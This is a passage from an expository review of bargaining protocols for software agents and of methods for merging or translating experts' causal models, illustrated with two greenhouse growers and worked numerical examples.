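(utility of its own proposal − utility of the other's proposal) ÷ utility of its own proposal.

The agent with the lower figure concedes just enough that the other agent will have to concede next. If the figures are equal, both concede. A lower figure means the agent would lose more if the talks broke down, relative to what it would lose by giving in.

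Ada opens by proposing all seedlings, and Ben proposes all tomatoes. By giving in, Ada would lose 7 of the 10 she is asking for, and Ben would lose 7 of his 9. Ada would lose the smaller share, so she concedes.

| Round | Ada proposes | Ben proposes | Ada's willingness | Ben's willingness | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 2) | (3, 9) | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/9 = 0.78 | Ada |
| 2 | (8, 5) | (3, 9) | 5/8 = 0.63 | 4/9 = 0.44 | Ben |
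| 3 | (8, 5) | (6, 7) | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/7 = 0.29 | Ada |
| 4 | (6, 7) | (6, 7) | | | Deal |

They end up growing mostly tomatoes. The economist John Harsanyi later gave a reason for using this ratio. Suppose that in the first round Ada can either accept Ben's proposal, which is worth 3 to her, or insist on her own, which is worth 10 if Ben gives way. If he refuses with probability p, insisting is worth (1 − p) × 10, which is more than 3 only if p is below 0.7. Her willingness to risk conflict is therefore the highest chance of breakdown at which insisting still makes sense.

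The final deal also has the highest product of utilities in the list because of how the agents decide who gives way. Ada's figure is 1 minus the ratio of her utility from Ben's proposal to her utility from her own, and Ben's is calculated the same way from his utilities. Rearranging the inequality between the two figures shows that Ada's is lower exactly when her proposal has the lower product. So in every round the agent whose proposal has the lower product gives way, and the talks lead to the deal with the highest product.

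Zeuthen's rule has a weakness at the end of the talks. Suppose both agents are equally willing to risk conflict and one more concession would secure a deal. The rule requires both to concede, so either could gain by standing firm while the other gives way. If both stand firm, the talks fail. Endriss notes that agents can instead randomise between conceding and standing firm, but then they sometimes end up without a deal. He also describes a simpler protocol that avoids the problem. Each agent makes one proposal, and the proposal with the higher product wins, with a coin toss if they tie. An agent's best strategy is to propose its favourite among the packages with the highest product. Ada and Ben would both propose mostly tomatoes straight away.

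Under both protocols, an agent has to know its opponent's utility function to concede, since a concession is by definition something the opponent prefers. Endriss (2006) points this out in lecture slides titled *Bilateral Negotiation* and adds that assuming such knowledge isn't always suitable for software agents.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Choosing the deal with the highest product of utilities may look arbitrary, but John Nash derived it in 1950 from five conditions that he thought a fair deal should meet:

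- Neither party does worse than it would without a deal.
- The deal is Pareto optimal.
- If the parties are in identical positions, they get the same utility.
- Changing the scale or zero point of one party's utilities doesn't change the deal.
- Removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the deal. If the landlord banned an all-tomato greenhouse, for example, Ada and Ben should still choose mostly tomatoes.

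Nash proved that only one solution meets all five conditions. Each party's gain from a deal is its utility minus what it would get if they failed to agree, and the parties choose the deal with the highest product of gains. Nash used the product rather than the sum because of the condition about scale. If Ada multiplied all her utilities by ten, every product in the table would also be ten times larger, and the deal for mostly tomatoes would still have the highest. But the deal for all seedlings would now have the highest sum, 100 + 2 = 102, although nothing about the greenhouse had changed.

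Nash assumed that the parties can also choose any mixture of deals, such as a lottery. If Ada and Ben are willing to use one, the solution becomes mostly tomatoes with probability 0.75 and mostly seedlings with probability 0.25. That gives each an expected utility of 6.5, and the product, 6.5 × 6.5 = 42.25, is just above 42.

The disagreement outcome has a larger effect. Suppose a neighbour offers Ada greenhouse space worth 5 to her, while Ben still has no alternative. Her gains from the four packages are now 5, 3, 1 and −2, and the products for the three she would accept are 10, 15 and 7. The solution moves to mostly seedlings, and Ada gets 8 instead of 6 without using the neighbour's space. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) makes the corresponding point about strategy, that an agent with a good fallback can hold out for better outcomes because failing to agree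 may do it little harm.

When two agents toss a coin for the right to pursue their own goals, Nash's solution gives each an even chance, no matter how much more one of them values winning. If winning is worth 8 to one agent and 2 to the other, after costs, their expected gains are 4 and 1. Always letting the first agent win would produce 8 in total instead of 5, but leave the second with nothing. The first agent could compensate the second with money, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein exclude such payments from their model.

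### Alternating offers and delay

Nash described the deal but didn't model how the parties reach it. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargaining in which the parties take turns making offers and delay makes any deal less valuable. Suppose Ada and Ben are dividing a £100 rebate, and each round of delay multiplies the value of any share by 0.9. Let x be the fraction that goes to whoever is proposing. If Ben refuses Ada's offer, he becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth 0.9x to him now. Ada therefore has to offer him 0.9x, and she keeps 1 − 0.9x. Her share as proposer is x, so 1 − 0.9x = x, which gives x = 1/1.9, or about 0.53. She offers Ben about £47 and he accepts immediately.

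Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome if neither party believes threats that the other wouldn't carry out. Ben could say he will refuse anything under £60, but when Ada offers £47, he would do worse by waiting. The prospect of delay determines the split, even though Ada and Ben agree immediately. As the time between offers shrinks, the factor of 0.9 approaches 1 and each share approaches one half, which is also Nash's solution to this problem.

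The more patient party gets more. If each round of delay reduces a share to 0.9 of its previous value for Ada but 0.8 for Ben, she gets (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 71%, when she proposes first. Even when Ben goes first, she gets about 64%. A fixed deadline can matter even more. If Ada and Ben must order their plants tonight and Ada makes the last offer, she can propose all seedlings, and Ben will accept because 2 is better than 0.

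Negotiation among three or more agents requires further choices about the rules. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) sets out protocols for this. In one, an agent may make a bid on its turn, accept the latest bid, or walk away and end the talks. In another, all the agents make bids and then vote on them, and nobody can walk away. Step-by-step concession is also harder to define, because an offer that pleases one partner may displease another. Endriss compares seven definitions. If a concession need only please one other agent, an agent can switch back and forth between two offers forever. Requiring it to please every other agent prevents this, but an agent may have no such offer to make.

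### Lying about goals

Choosing the highest product gives agents a reason to pretend they want a deal less than they do. If Ada convinces Ben that a greenhouse of mostly tomatoes is worth only 5 to her instead of 6, its product falls from 42 to 35. The solution then becomes mostly seedlings, which is worth 8 to her.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that an agent can get the same advantage by lying about the goal itself. In their example, one robot wants the black block on top of a grey block in slot 2, and the other wants the white block on top of a grey block in slot 1. Achieving either goal alone would cost 8, and each robot values its goal at that amount. A joint plan achieves both goals for a total cost of 8. If each robot is equally likely to take either role in the plan, its expected cost is 4, so it gains 4.

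The first robot could lie by claiming it would accept the black block on top of any block in slot 2. It could apparently achieve that alone in two operations, so it can't credibly agree to do more than two. The second robot has to do the other six. The first robot's utility appears to be 0 but is really 6, while the second robot's falls to 2. The lie works because the only end state that satisfies both the second robot's goal and the false one also satisfies the first robot's true goal.

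This kind of lie works only when actions have side effects. If agents only exchange separate errands, such as delivering letters, nobody will deliver a letter that its owner has kept secret. In a shared greenhouse, though, Ben's heating keeps Ada's seedlings warm even if she hides that she cares about them.

In other cases, agents know one another's goals but not how much those goals are worth to one another. Zlotkin and Rosenschein have the agents declare these values before they bargain, and compare two rules for when both declare less than the work it would take to act alone. The strict rule ends the talks, while the tolerant rule lets them continue. Suppose Ada or Ben could repair the greenhouse alone in six hours, or they could split the repair into a three-hour job and a five-hour job. The repair is worth five hours' work to each. Unless one of them overstates that value, the strict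 rule ends the talks, even though both could have gained from sharing the work.

Under the tolerant rule, if Ada and Ben both declare honestly, each has an even chance of getting either job, so each expects to work four hours and gain 1. But if Ada declares a worth of 3, she can accept only the three-hour job, so she gains 2 and Ben gains nothing. If Ben also declares 3, their declared worths total 6, less than the 8 hours required, and the repair doesn't happen. The tolerant rule therefore allows more good deals but also rewards lying. Neither rule makes honesty the best strategy in general, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein found no mechanism that does so when the goals themselves are private.

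### Exchanging reasons

Keeping goals vague also has a drawback, because the other side may know a better way to reach them. Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2004), in *Argumentation-based negotiation*, give the example of a union that rejects a pension offer. Management may keep drafting pension plans unless the union explains that it wants shorter working hours, which would let management make an offer about hours. In argumentation-based negotiation, agents can send such criticisms and justifications with their proposals, as well as threats and promises of rewards.

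Interest-based negotiation focuses on the goals behind a demand. *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* (Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum, 2003) illustrates it with two children fighting over a banana. One wants to eat it, and the other wants the peel so that the teacher will slip on it. If they explain their goals, both can get everything they want.

The cost dispute offers a similar opportunity. Ada objects to ventilating only because of the draught on her seedlings. If she tells Ben this, he might offer to move them first. Suppose moving them protects them completely but makes ventilating worth 0.5 less to Ben. Ventilating is then worth 6 to Ada and 5.5 to Ben, more than the 5 each would expect from a coin toss. They could not have reached this deal by bargaining only over the original options of heating and ventilating, because neither included moving the seedlings.

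In their formal account, Rahwan and colleagues connect each goal to the beliefs that justify it, the subgoals that would achieve it and the higher goals that it serves. Another agent can challenge any of these. If Ben wants to heat the greenhouse, Ada might reply in several ways:

- There won't be a frost tonight, which challenges the belief that justifies his goal.
- They can't get enough fuel, which challenges a subgoal.
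- The burner is too small to warm the whole greenhouse, which challenges the link between the subgoals and the goal.
- Warmth won't save the crop, because the danger is mould. This challenges the link between heating and the higher goal.
- Opening the vents would also save the crop, which offers another way to reach the higher goal.

If one of these arguments changes Ben's beliefs, he may stop wanting to heat, even though he still wants the crop to survive. Ada has less influence over what he wants for its own sake. Rahwan and colleagues point out that an agent can show that a belief is wrong, but a buyer who wants a green car because he likes green isn't making a mistake.

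Bargaining over subgoals needs a causal model, because agents adopt a subgoal in the belief that it serves a higher goal, and that belief may be wrong. When Ada says that warmth won't save the crop, she is making a claim about the intervention do(heater = on), which she and Ben could test on their cold frames. In the formal account, however, a link is only a statement that one goal serves another, with no probability or mechanism. An agent can defend some links by presenting a plan, but Rahwan and colleagues assume for now that the links have no further justification of their own. If someone asks for reasons to accept such a link, the dialogue rules allow only an appeal to social authority in reply, which may settle who gives way but doesn't establish whether warmth saves the crop.

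Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that agents may find a better deal by explaining their motives but get a larger share of it by hiding them. They think hiding makes more sense when agents know the domain well and have settled preferences, and that sharing may be better when their knowledge is limited. Amgoud and Vesic (2012) report that, in their formal framework, exchanging arguments can improve the outcome of a negotiation but never make it worse. Real arguments can still mislead, as Ada's inflated heating figure would mislead Ben in the cost dispute.

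### Bargaining without a shared causal model

Most of these methods start from a list of possible outcomes and assume that the agents agree on what each plan will lead to. In a state-oriented domain, both agents know which end state each joint plan will produce. Zeuthen's rule and Nash's solution start from only the agents' utilities.

Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney, in *Bargaining and Argument-based Negotiation*, drop this assumption and let each agent have its own beliefs about what actions do. In their example, a buyer values safety at 18 and cheap spare parts at 12, and any car costs 10. He believes that a Volvo offers only safety and a Toyota only cheap parts, so he expects 18 − 10 = 8 from the Volvo and 12 − 10 = 2 from the Toyota, and he bargains for the Volvo. If the Toyota is just as safe, it would have given him 18 + 12 − 10 = 20. Improving his bargaining strategy wouldn't fix this,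 because agents who only exchange offers can never agree on a deal that one of them wrongly believes to be bad. An agent that doesn't know what a deal would lead to can't rate it, so it may miss the deal too.

Agents that bargain correctly from different beliefs can still agree on a worse plan, as in the model dispute. Ada expects 8 from ventilating to prevent mould and 4 from heating to prevent frost, and Ben expects the reverse. The product of their expected values is 32 for either plan. A fair coin toss between the plans is worth 6 to each of them by their own estimates, which gives a product of 36. Nash's solution, which maximises this product, is therefore to toss the coin. If Ada's model is correct, the toss has a true expected value of 6 for each of them, while ventilating would have given each of them 8.

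A coin toss can decide who bears the burden in the cost dispute, but in the model dispute it only gives the growers an even chance of choosing the worse plan. Arguing might persuade one of them to give up a mistaken belief, but mould and frost might both threaten the crop. Each grower would then be partly right, and they would need a way to combine their two causal models into one.

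## When can two causal models be merged into one?

Merging models means building one causal model from several agents' models. Three or more agents could try voting on each causal link, but *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, an aid agency consults three experts about the risk of famine. All three agree that rainfall affects crop yields, but they disagree about the other links.

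| Link | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop yields → famine | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Famine → political conflict | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Political conflict → crop yields | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of the three experts support each link, so a majority vote produces a loop that none of them believes in, where poor yields cause famine, famine causes conflict, and conflict causes poor yields.

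If a causal model has no loops, its equations have exactly one solution for any given outside factors, and an agent can find it by working from causes to effects. A loop can remove this guarantee. Suppose each event in the famine loop happens exactly when the one before it does. The equations then hold whether all three events happen or none do, so the agency can't use the model to predict whether there will be a famine.

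### The impossibility theorem

Other voting rules have similar problems. A causal graph shows a model's variables with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Bradley and colleagues list four conditions that a rule for combining such graphs might meet:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of loop-free graphs that the experts could hold.
- Acyclicity: the combined graph never contains a loop.
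- Unbiasedness: whether the group accepts a link depends only on which experts accept that link, and the rule treats accepting and rejecting it alike.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no expert whose graph always becomes the group's graph.

No rule can meet all four conditions when there are three or more variables, because accepting some links rules out others, while unbiasedness requires a separate decision on each link. This theorem is related to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem on combining preferences. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) proves a more general impossibility theorem for combining graphs, whatever their links represent.

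Bradley and colleagues then consider giving up each condition. They are reluctant to allow loops, because researchers widely agree that causal relations don't contain them.

A group can give up universal domain if its members already agree on enough. If they agree on the order of events and accept that causes come before effects, every link points forward in time, so no vote can create a loop. This would work in the greenhouse, where the growers open the vents in the evening, the air dries overnight, and mould has or hasn't appeared by morning. Dating each variable might also help the aid agency, because it turns a loop into a chain in which a famine this year could cause a conflict next year that damages the following harvest. Majority voting also avoids loops if the experts can be lined up so that, for every link, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on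 the other. With an odd number of experts, the majority's graph is then the middle expert's graph.

Requiring more than a simple majority means no longer treating acceptance and rejection equally. With n experts and m variables, the merged graph cannot contain a loop if each link needs the support of more than n × (m − 1)/m experts. A loop has at most m links. If each link has that much support, fewer than n/m experts reject it, so fewer than n experts reject at least one link in the loop. At least one expert would then have to accept every link, which is impossible because no expert's graph contains a loop. Twenty experts with four variables would need 16 votes for each link. The three famine experts would have to be unanimous, and only the link from rainfall to crop yields would remain.

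The decision on one link can also depend on the decisions on others. The agency might vote on the links one at a time and reject any that would complete a loop. If it starts at the top of the table, it accepts the first two links and has to reject the last, which leaves expert 1's graph. A different order would leave expert 2's or expert 3's, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. The agency could instead look for the loop-free graph with the fewest differences from the experts' graphs. Here the experts' own graphs tie, with four differences each, so the agency would need a tie-breaker. It could also let one trusted expert draw the graph and consult everyone about the probabilities.

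Averaging probabilities without agreeing on a graph can also create a connection that neither party believes in. Suppose two growers, Ada and Ben, agree that frost and burner failure are independent. Ben gives frost a probability of 0.8 and burner failure 0.5, so both together have a probability of 0.40. Ada's figures are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02. The averages are 0.5 for frost, 0.3 for failure and 0.21 for both. If the events were independent, the last figure would be 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The averages instead imply that the burner fails on 42% of frosty nights and 18% of other nights.

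Genest and Wagner proved in 1984 that weighted averages have this fault unless one expert gets all the weight, and that many other rules have it too. Bradley and colleagues therefore recommend that the group agree first on a graph and then on the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Ada and Ben would average their estimates for each event separately and multiply the two averages, which gives 0.15 and keeps the events independent.

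Voting on links can also discard a conclusion that every agent shares. Suppose three agents believe that ventilation prevents mould, but one thinks it works by lowering humidity, another by cooling the leaves, and the third by blowing away spores. No link gets a majority, so the combined graph shows no connection between ventilation and mould. Bradley and colleagues describe this problem but don't propose a solution.

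### Using the more detailed model

Alrajeh and colleagues imagine a policymaker who consults several experts, each with a causal model. To merge them, the policymaker checks, for each variable that two models share, whether one model contains everything the other does about that variable's causes. If so, the merged model uses the equation from the more detailed one.

Suppose Ada and Ben have the following models.

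| Variable | Ada's model | Ben's model |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | Depends on the growers' choice | Depends on the growers' choice |
| Humidity | High if the vents are shut | Not included |
| Mould | Appears if humidity is high | Appears if the vents are shut |
| Crop loss | Not included | Happens if mould appears |

Ada's model dominates Ben's on mould if three conditions hold:

- Matching causes: trace the causes of mould backwards through Ada's model, stopping on each path at the first variable that Ben's model also contains. The variables found this way must be exactly Ben's direct causes of mould. Here the path runs from mould through humidity, which Ben doesn't have, to ventilation, which is his only direct cause.
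- No side routes: in Ada's model, every path from an outside factor to mould must pass through one of Ben's direct causes. The only outside factor here is the growers' choice, and it affects mould only through ventilation.
- Same results: if someone sets the other shared variables to any values, mould must come out the same in both models, whatever the outside factors are. In both models, opening the vents prevents mould and shutting them causes it.

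Two models are fully compatible if their shared variables have the same possible values and, for every shared variable with an equation in at least one model, one model dominates the other on that variable. Ada's model could dominate on mould and Ben's on another variable.

The merged model contains every variable from both models. A variable that appears in only one model keeps its equation, and a shared variable gets its equation from the model that dominates on it. If each model dominates the other on the same shared variable, their equations for it are identical.

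Ada and Ben's merged model runs from ventilation to humidity to mould to crop loss. It takes the equations for humidity and mould from Ada's model and the equation for crop loss from Ben's. They can now work out that a dehumidifier would save the crop even with the vents shut, because do(humidity = low) prevents mould and therefore crop loss. Neither could have worked this out alone, because Ada's model doesn't include crop loss and Ben's doesn't include humidity.

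If Ada's model also had wet weather raising the humidity, weather would affect mould without passing through ventilation, and this one side route would stop her model from dominating Ben's. Alrajeh and colleagues handle such factors by giving them default values. If Ben has seen the greenhouse only in dry weather, the growers can make dry weather the default. The two models then give the same results under that default, and the growers can merge them relative to it. The merged model can still contradict Ben's on a wet night, but he has no experience of those.

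Alrajeh and colleagues prove that merging two fully compatible models always gives one well-defined model without loops. They also prove the following:

- If an original model contains two variables, one is a direct or indirect cause of the other in the merged model exactly when it was in the original.
- Every statement about an original model's equation-determined variables that is true in that model, including statements about interventions, is true in the merged model as long as any unshared outside factors have their default values.
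- The order of merging doesn't matter, provided that the models are compatible in pairs and each is also compatible with the merger of the others.

No expert has to give up a conclusion to accept the merged model, at least under the default conditions, because the experts had no real disagreement. If two fully compatible models contain the same variables, they must also have the same equations.

Alrajeh and colleagues claim that their rule meets every condition of the impossibility theorem except the equal treatment of accepting and rejecting a link, which they consider unreasonable. But the theorem also assumes universal domain, meaning that a rule gives a result for every combination of graphs. Their rule gives no result for incompatible models, so it doesn't meet that condition either.

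### One extra link

Suppose Ada's and Ben's models both include the heater, but only Ben's has a direct link from heating to mould. He thinks mould appears only when the vents are shut and the heater is off.

The models now fail the requirement for matching causes, whichever model we start from. In Ben's model, the direct causes of mould are ventilation and heating, but tracing mould backwards in Ada's model leads only to ventilation. In Ada's model, the direct cause is humidity, but tracing mould backwards in Ben's model leads to ventilation and heating. The models also fail the requirement for the same results, because shutting the vents and turning on the heater causes mould in Ada's model but not in Ben's.

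The famine models in Alrajeh and colleagues can't be merged either, for a similar reason. Two experts agree that rainfall affects crop yields and that yields affect famine. One thinks that political conflict affects famine only by reducing yields, while the other thinks it affects famine directly and doesn't affect yields. Neither model dominates the other on famine or on yields. Adding detail can't reconcile them, because both models already contain conflict, yields and famine.

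Two models of domestic violence are easier to merge. In the first, arrest policy affects the amount of violence, violence affects whether the victim calls the police, and the call affects whether an arrest follows. In the second, violence affects arrest directly, and arrest affects repeat violence through formal and informal sanctions. The models share only two variables, violence and arrest. The first model adds the victim's call as a step between them, so it meets the requirement for matching causes on both.

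Sampson and colleagues had already combined these models informally, and the merge rule gives the same graph. The merged graph connects arrest policy with repeat violence, which neither original model did. But the experts supplied arrows without equations, so Alrajeh and colleagues have to assume that the models give the same results. They also have to assume either that any outside factors behind arrest policy appear in the second model as causes of violence, or that those factors had default values. For some arrows, including the one from violence to arrest, the experts didn't say whether the effect was positive or negative.

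### Merging parts of models

Experts may name different causes because they have thought about different things. Suppose Ada thinks damp air causes mould and Ben thinks infected compost does, and neither model includes the other's cause. If the defaults are dry air and clean compost, both models predict no mould. Alrajeh and colleagues call such models partially, but not fully, compatible. Partial compatibility requires the models to agree about the direct causes they share and to give the same results under the defaults.

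The merged model includes both causes of mould, but it has a gap because neither grower knows what happens when damp air and infected compost occur together. The growers can accept a conclusion from this model only if it holds for every way of filling the gap. In the dispute about heating, both models contain the heater but only Ben's links it to mould, so those models aren't even partially compatible.

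A policymaker can also divide a model into blocks, ordered so that no variable in a later block affects one in an earlier block, and merge only the blocks that fit. Alrajeh and colleagues apply this to two models of prison radicalisation they built from a published account of Pennsylvania and Texas. In both models, the causes of radicalisation are disorder, weak boundaries between prisoners and radical communities outside, and missionary leaders inside. The models differ in the causes of disorder, which are corruption, lax management and free movement in one, and rapid growth in prisoner numbers, deprivation and letting inmates help keep order in the other.

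The blocks about the boundary with outside communities are fully compatible. According to the merged block, rules about street clothing or access for religious leaders could change that boundary in either prison. If radicalisation requires all three factors, such rules could prevent it even though the experts still disagree about disorder.

Blocks can also correspond to areas of expertise. In 2007 Peter Connelly, a child in Britain, died after prolonged abuse, and the inquiry examined the police, the courts, doctors and social services separately. Alrajeh and colleagues show how to connect such accounts. They have to divide social services into two blocks, because a family visit could lead to a court hearing, which then affected whether the child went on the Child Protection Register. They also find that several blocks fit the earlier death of another child, Victoria Climbié, so investigators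 could reuse them.

### Acting before the experts agree

If the models remain incompatible, the policymaker can give each one a probability. Alrajeh and colleagues start with the policymaker's confidence in each expert and treat the experts' chances of being right as independent. For every set of experts whose models can be merged, they calculate the probability that exactly those experts are right, then divide it by the total for all such sets so that the results add up to 1.

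In the famine example, expert A thinks that conflict affects famine only through crop yields, and expert B thinks it affects famine directly. Expert C agrees with B but adds government corruption as a cause of conflict. The policymaker's confidence is 0.4 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.5 in C. Only B's and C's models can be merged.

| Experts who are right | Calculation | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
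| A only | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| B only | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| C only | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| B and C | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The probability that an intervention works is the sum of the probabilities of the models in which it works. For example, a plan to protect food deliveries from fighting might work only if conflict affects famine directly. Its probability of working would then be 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.86.

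Even compatible experts may be wrong, so a merged model doesn't automatically get a high probability. For the domestic-violence models, with confidence of 0.6 in one expert and 0.7 in the other, the formula gives the merged model 0.48. (Alrajeh and colleagues print 0.41, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

In the dispute over heating and mould, suppose an adviser has confidence of 0.6 in Ada's model and 0.5 in Ben's. The models can't both be right, so the adviser multiplies the confidence that each is right by the confidence that the other is wrong. This gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for Ada's model and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for Ben's, which scale to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Heating prevents mould only in Ben's model, so it has a 0.4 chance of working, while opening the vents prevents mould in both. If both plans cost the same and mould is the only danger, the growers should open the vents,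 and they don't need to settle the dispute about heating first.

An expert who is unsure can submit several models and divide the policymaker's confidence among them. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly, and ten experts with compatible models produce 1,023. The assumption that the experts are independent is also doubtful if they learned from the same sources, because they may all have made the same mistake.

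### Experts who studied different things

If Ada's model has no arrow from heating to mould, she may have tested heating and found no effect, or she may never have considered it. The causal graph looks the same in both cases. In *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2018) therefore give each model a list of the possible causes its author considered for each variable.

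On their account, Ben's model can explain Ada's with respect to mould if three conditions hold:

- Mould has the same possible values in both models.
- Ben considered every possible cause of mould that Ada considered.
- For every intervention on the causes Ada considered, any result in her model can also occur in Ben's model under some setting of its outside factors.

For simplicity, this example ignores humidity. Ada considered only ventilation and found that mould appeared whenever the vents were shut. Ben also considered heating, and in his model mould appears only if the vents are shut and the heater is off. His model can explain her observations if her heater was always off, so the merged model uses his equation for mould. But if Ada found mould with the vents shut and the heater on, his model can't explain that result. Their models then conflict, and Ada and Ben need more evidence.

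Unlike the merge rule of Alrajeh and colleagues, this one can overturn an expert's conclusion. In one example from Friedenberg and Halpern, a chemical reaction depends on the combined amount of two substances. The first expert knows that it needs at least 9 units in freezing conditions, 5 in cool ones and 4 in hot ones. The second expert thinks 5 units are enough at any temperature, but she knows that freezing adds 2 units to the supply of one substance, which the first expert overlooked. The merged model takes the reaction's thresholds from the first expert and the supply from the second. Each substance starts with at most 3 units, so in freezing conditions the supply reaches at most 3 + 5 = 8 units and the reaction never happens. The second expert's own model predicts that it happens whenever the supply reaches 5 units.

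Merging this way can also create a loop. Suppose one expert has the links A → B and C → D, and the other has B → C and D → A. Neither has considered what causes the variables that the other explains, so the rule accepts all four links, which form a loop. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest combining the two graphs and checking for loops, which a computer can do quickly. The merged model won't have a loop if the combined graph has none, and it may not have one even if the combined graph does, because the rule sometimes drops a link.

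Some possible explanations are hard to believe. Ben's explanation of Ada's results assumes only that the heater was off. It would be less convincing if he had to assume that the heater had gone on and off in just the right pattern. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore count how many different settings of the outside factors an explanation needs, and propose giving less weight to merged models that need more. In one of their examples, dividing each weight by this count reduces the probability of a merged model from 0.47 to 0.28.

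All these checks can require a lot of computation. The equation for a variable with 20 on-off causes must cover more than a million combinations. If the models list every combination in tables, the time to check full compatibility grows only polynomially with the size of the tables, but the tables are enormous. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-hard if the equations are short formulas, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

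Checking whether one model can explain another is probably harder still. For every possible intervention, a program has to find outside factors that could account for the result. Friedenberg and Halpern prove that this problem is complete for the complexity class Π₂ᵖ, which contains co-NP. According to both papers, the checks should be manageable for the models that human experts produce, which tend to be small or loosely connected.

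### What negotiators would still need

In both papers, a policymaker collects the models, decides how much to trust each expert and chooses what to do. Ada and Ben have no policymaker, so if each wants more weight for their own model, they have to bargain over the confidence figures before they can use the formula.

They could also agree on every equation and still have the model dispute. Suppose both believe that ventilating saves the crop unless there is frost, and heating saves it unless there is mould. Ada thinks the probability that night is 0.6 for mould, 0.2 for frost, and 0.2 for neither. Ventilating then has a 0.8 chance of working and heating 0.4, which are her original figures. Ben swaps the probabilities of mould and frost, which gives his original figures. Their models merge immediately because the equations are identical, but the growers still disagree about what to do because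 the merge rule doesn't settle how likely the outside factors are.

The method also depends on experts being sincere. Suppose Ada knows only that ventilation prevents mould. Ben sells dehumidifiers and claims, without evidence, that ventilation works by lowering humidity. His model dominates hers because it gives the same results for ventilation and adds a step, so his equation for mould goes into the merged model. The merged model then predicts that a dehumidifier would prevent mould. None of the three conditions tests this claim, because they compare the models only on shared variables.

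Alrajeh and colleagues also assume that a variable's name means the same thing to every expert. If Ada uses "humidity" to mean relative humidity and Ben uses it to mean the amount of water in the air, heating lowers hers but not his, and merging their equations would produce a mistake. The growers therefore have to agree on what their terms mean before they compare models.

Work from 2025 and 2026 uses language models to merge causal graphs. *CausalSteward* (2026) divides a problem's variables into groups, builds a graph for each group and joins the graphs. If the division was correct, the merged graph only needs the links from each group's graph. Otherwise, one agent proposes the missing links between groups and another criticises the proposal. These agents have different jobs in building one graph, so neither has a rival model or interests of its own to defend.

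*Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) combines graphs produced by several statistical algorithms. It averages their support for each feature of the graph and uses a language model to adjust the weights when the result is close, so the weights can vary from one relation to another. Bradley and colleagues had criticised ordinary averaging for giving each expert the same weight on every subject, when a climatologist should count for more on rainfall and a political scientist on conflict. But the language model now decides which algorithms to trust, a job that would otherwise fall to the policymaker.

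Discussion among agents doesn't guarantee a better graph either. In *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025), language models play different experts and discuss whether one event causes another. Accuracy rose as the researchers added experts, up to the four they used. But in one example, only the common-sense expert gave the right answer, and the others did not accept it.

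Other recent papers treat merging causal knowledge as unfinished work. *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (2026) combines experts' answers to multiple-choice questions and leaves causal questions for future research. *Toward a Causal Data Management Ecosystem for Decision Making and Agentic AI* (2026) calls for an explicit causal graph that people and agents could share, and says this will require progress in several areas, including merging causal knowledge.

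A single graph may not always be the right aim. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) favours pooling the knowledge of many experts but warns that reducing their different graphs to one may hide valuable information. In *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (2025), agents keep their own causal models and use maps to relate them.

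## Can agents share causal knowledge without one common model?

Ada and Ben can't merge their causal models if both include the heater but only Ben's links it to mould. They could instead keep their own models and translate what the other sends. In *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025) propose a mathematical framework for this. They define an agent's causal knowledge as all the probability distributions its model gives for its variables, without intervention and under every possible one. Other agents see this knowledge only after translation into their own variables, and D'Acunto and Battiloro call the translated version relative causal knowledge.

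They argue that any exchange between different models needs a translation step. Suppose one agent's model has three variables and another's has four different ones. Even if the first agent could send everything it knows, the second couldn't use any of it without working out what it implies for its own variables. Agents with the same variables are a special case in which the translation changes nothing.

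D'Acunto and Battiloro also make the stronger claim that it is a mistake to ask for a single true causal model. They give the example of a sudden fall in a company's share price, which analysts blame on market sentiment, managers on a poor earnings report, large investors on coming regulation and small investors on social media. But all four could be contributing causes in one larger model, so the example doesn't establish the claim. In the greenhouse, Ada and Ben could find out whether heating prevents mould by testing it. Translation can still help agents who haven't found the answer yet.

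### Preserving the effects of interventions

A causal abstraction is a map from a detailed causal model to a coarser one that preserves the effects of interventions. Suppose the greenhouse has two benches with a heater under each, and every kilowatt of power warms the bench above it by 2 degrees. Ada's model has a variable for the power of each heater and the temperature rise at each bench. Ben's model has only the average power and the average rise, related by rise = 2 × power. The map from Ada's model to Ben's replaces each pair of values with its average.

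The map has interventional consistency if intervening and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting and then intervening. Suppose Ada sets the left heater to 2 kilowatts and the right one to 4. In her model the benches warm by 4 and 8 degrees, an average of 6 degrees. If they average the power first, they get 3 kilowatts, and Ben's equation also gives 6 degrees for that power.

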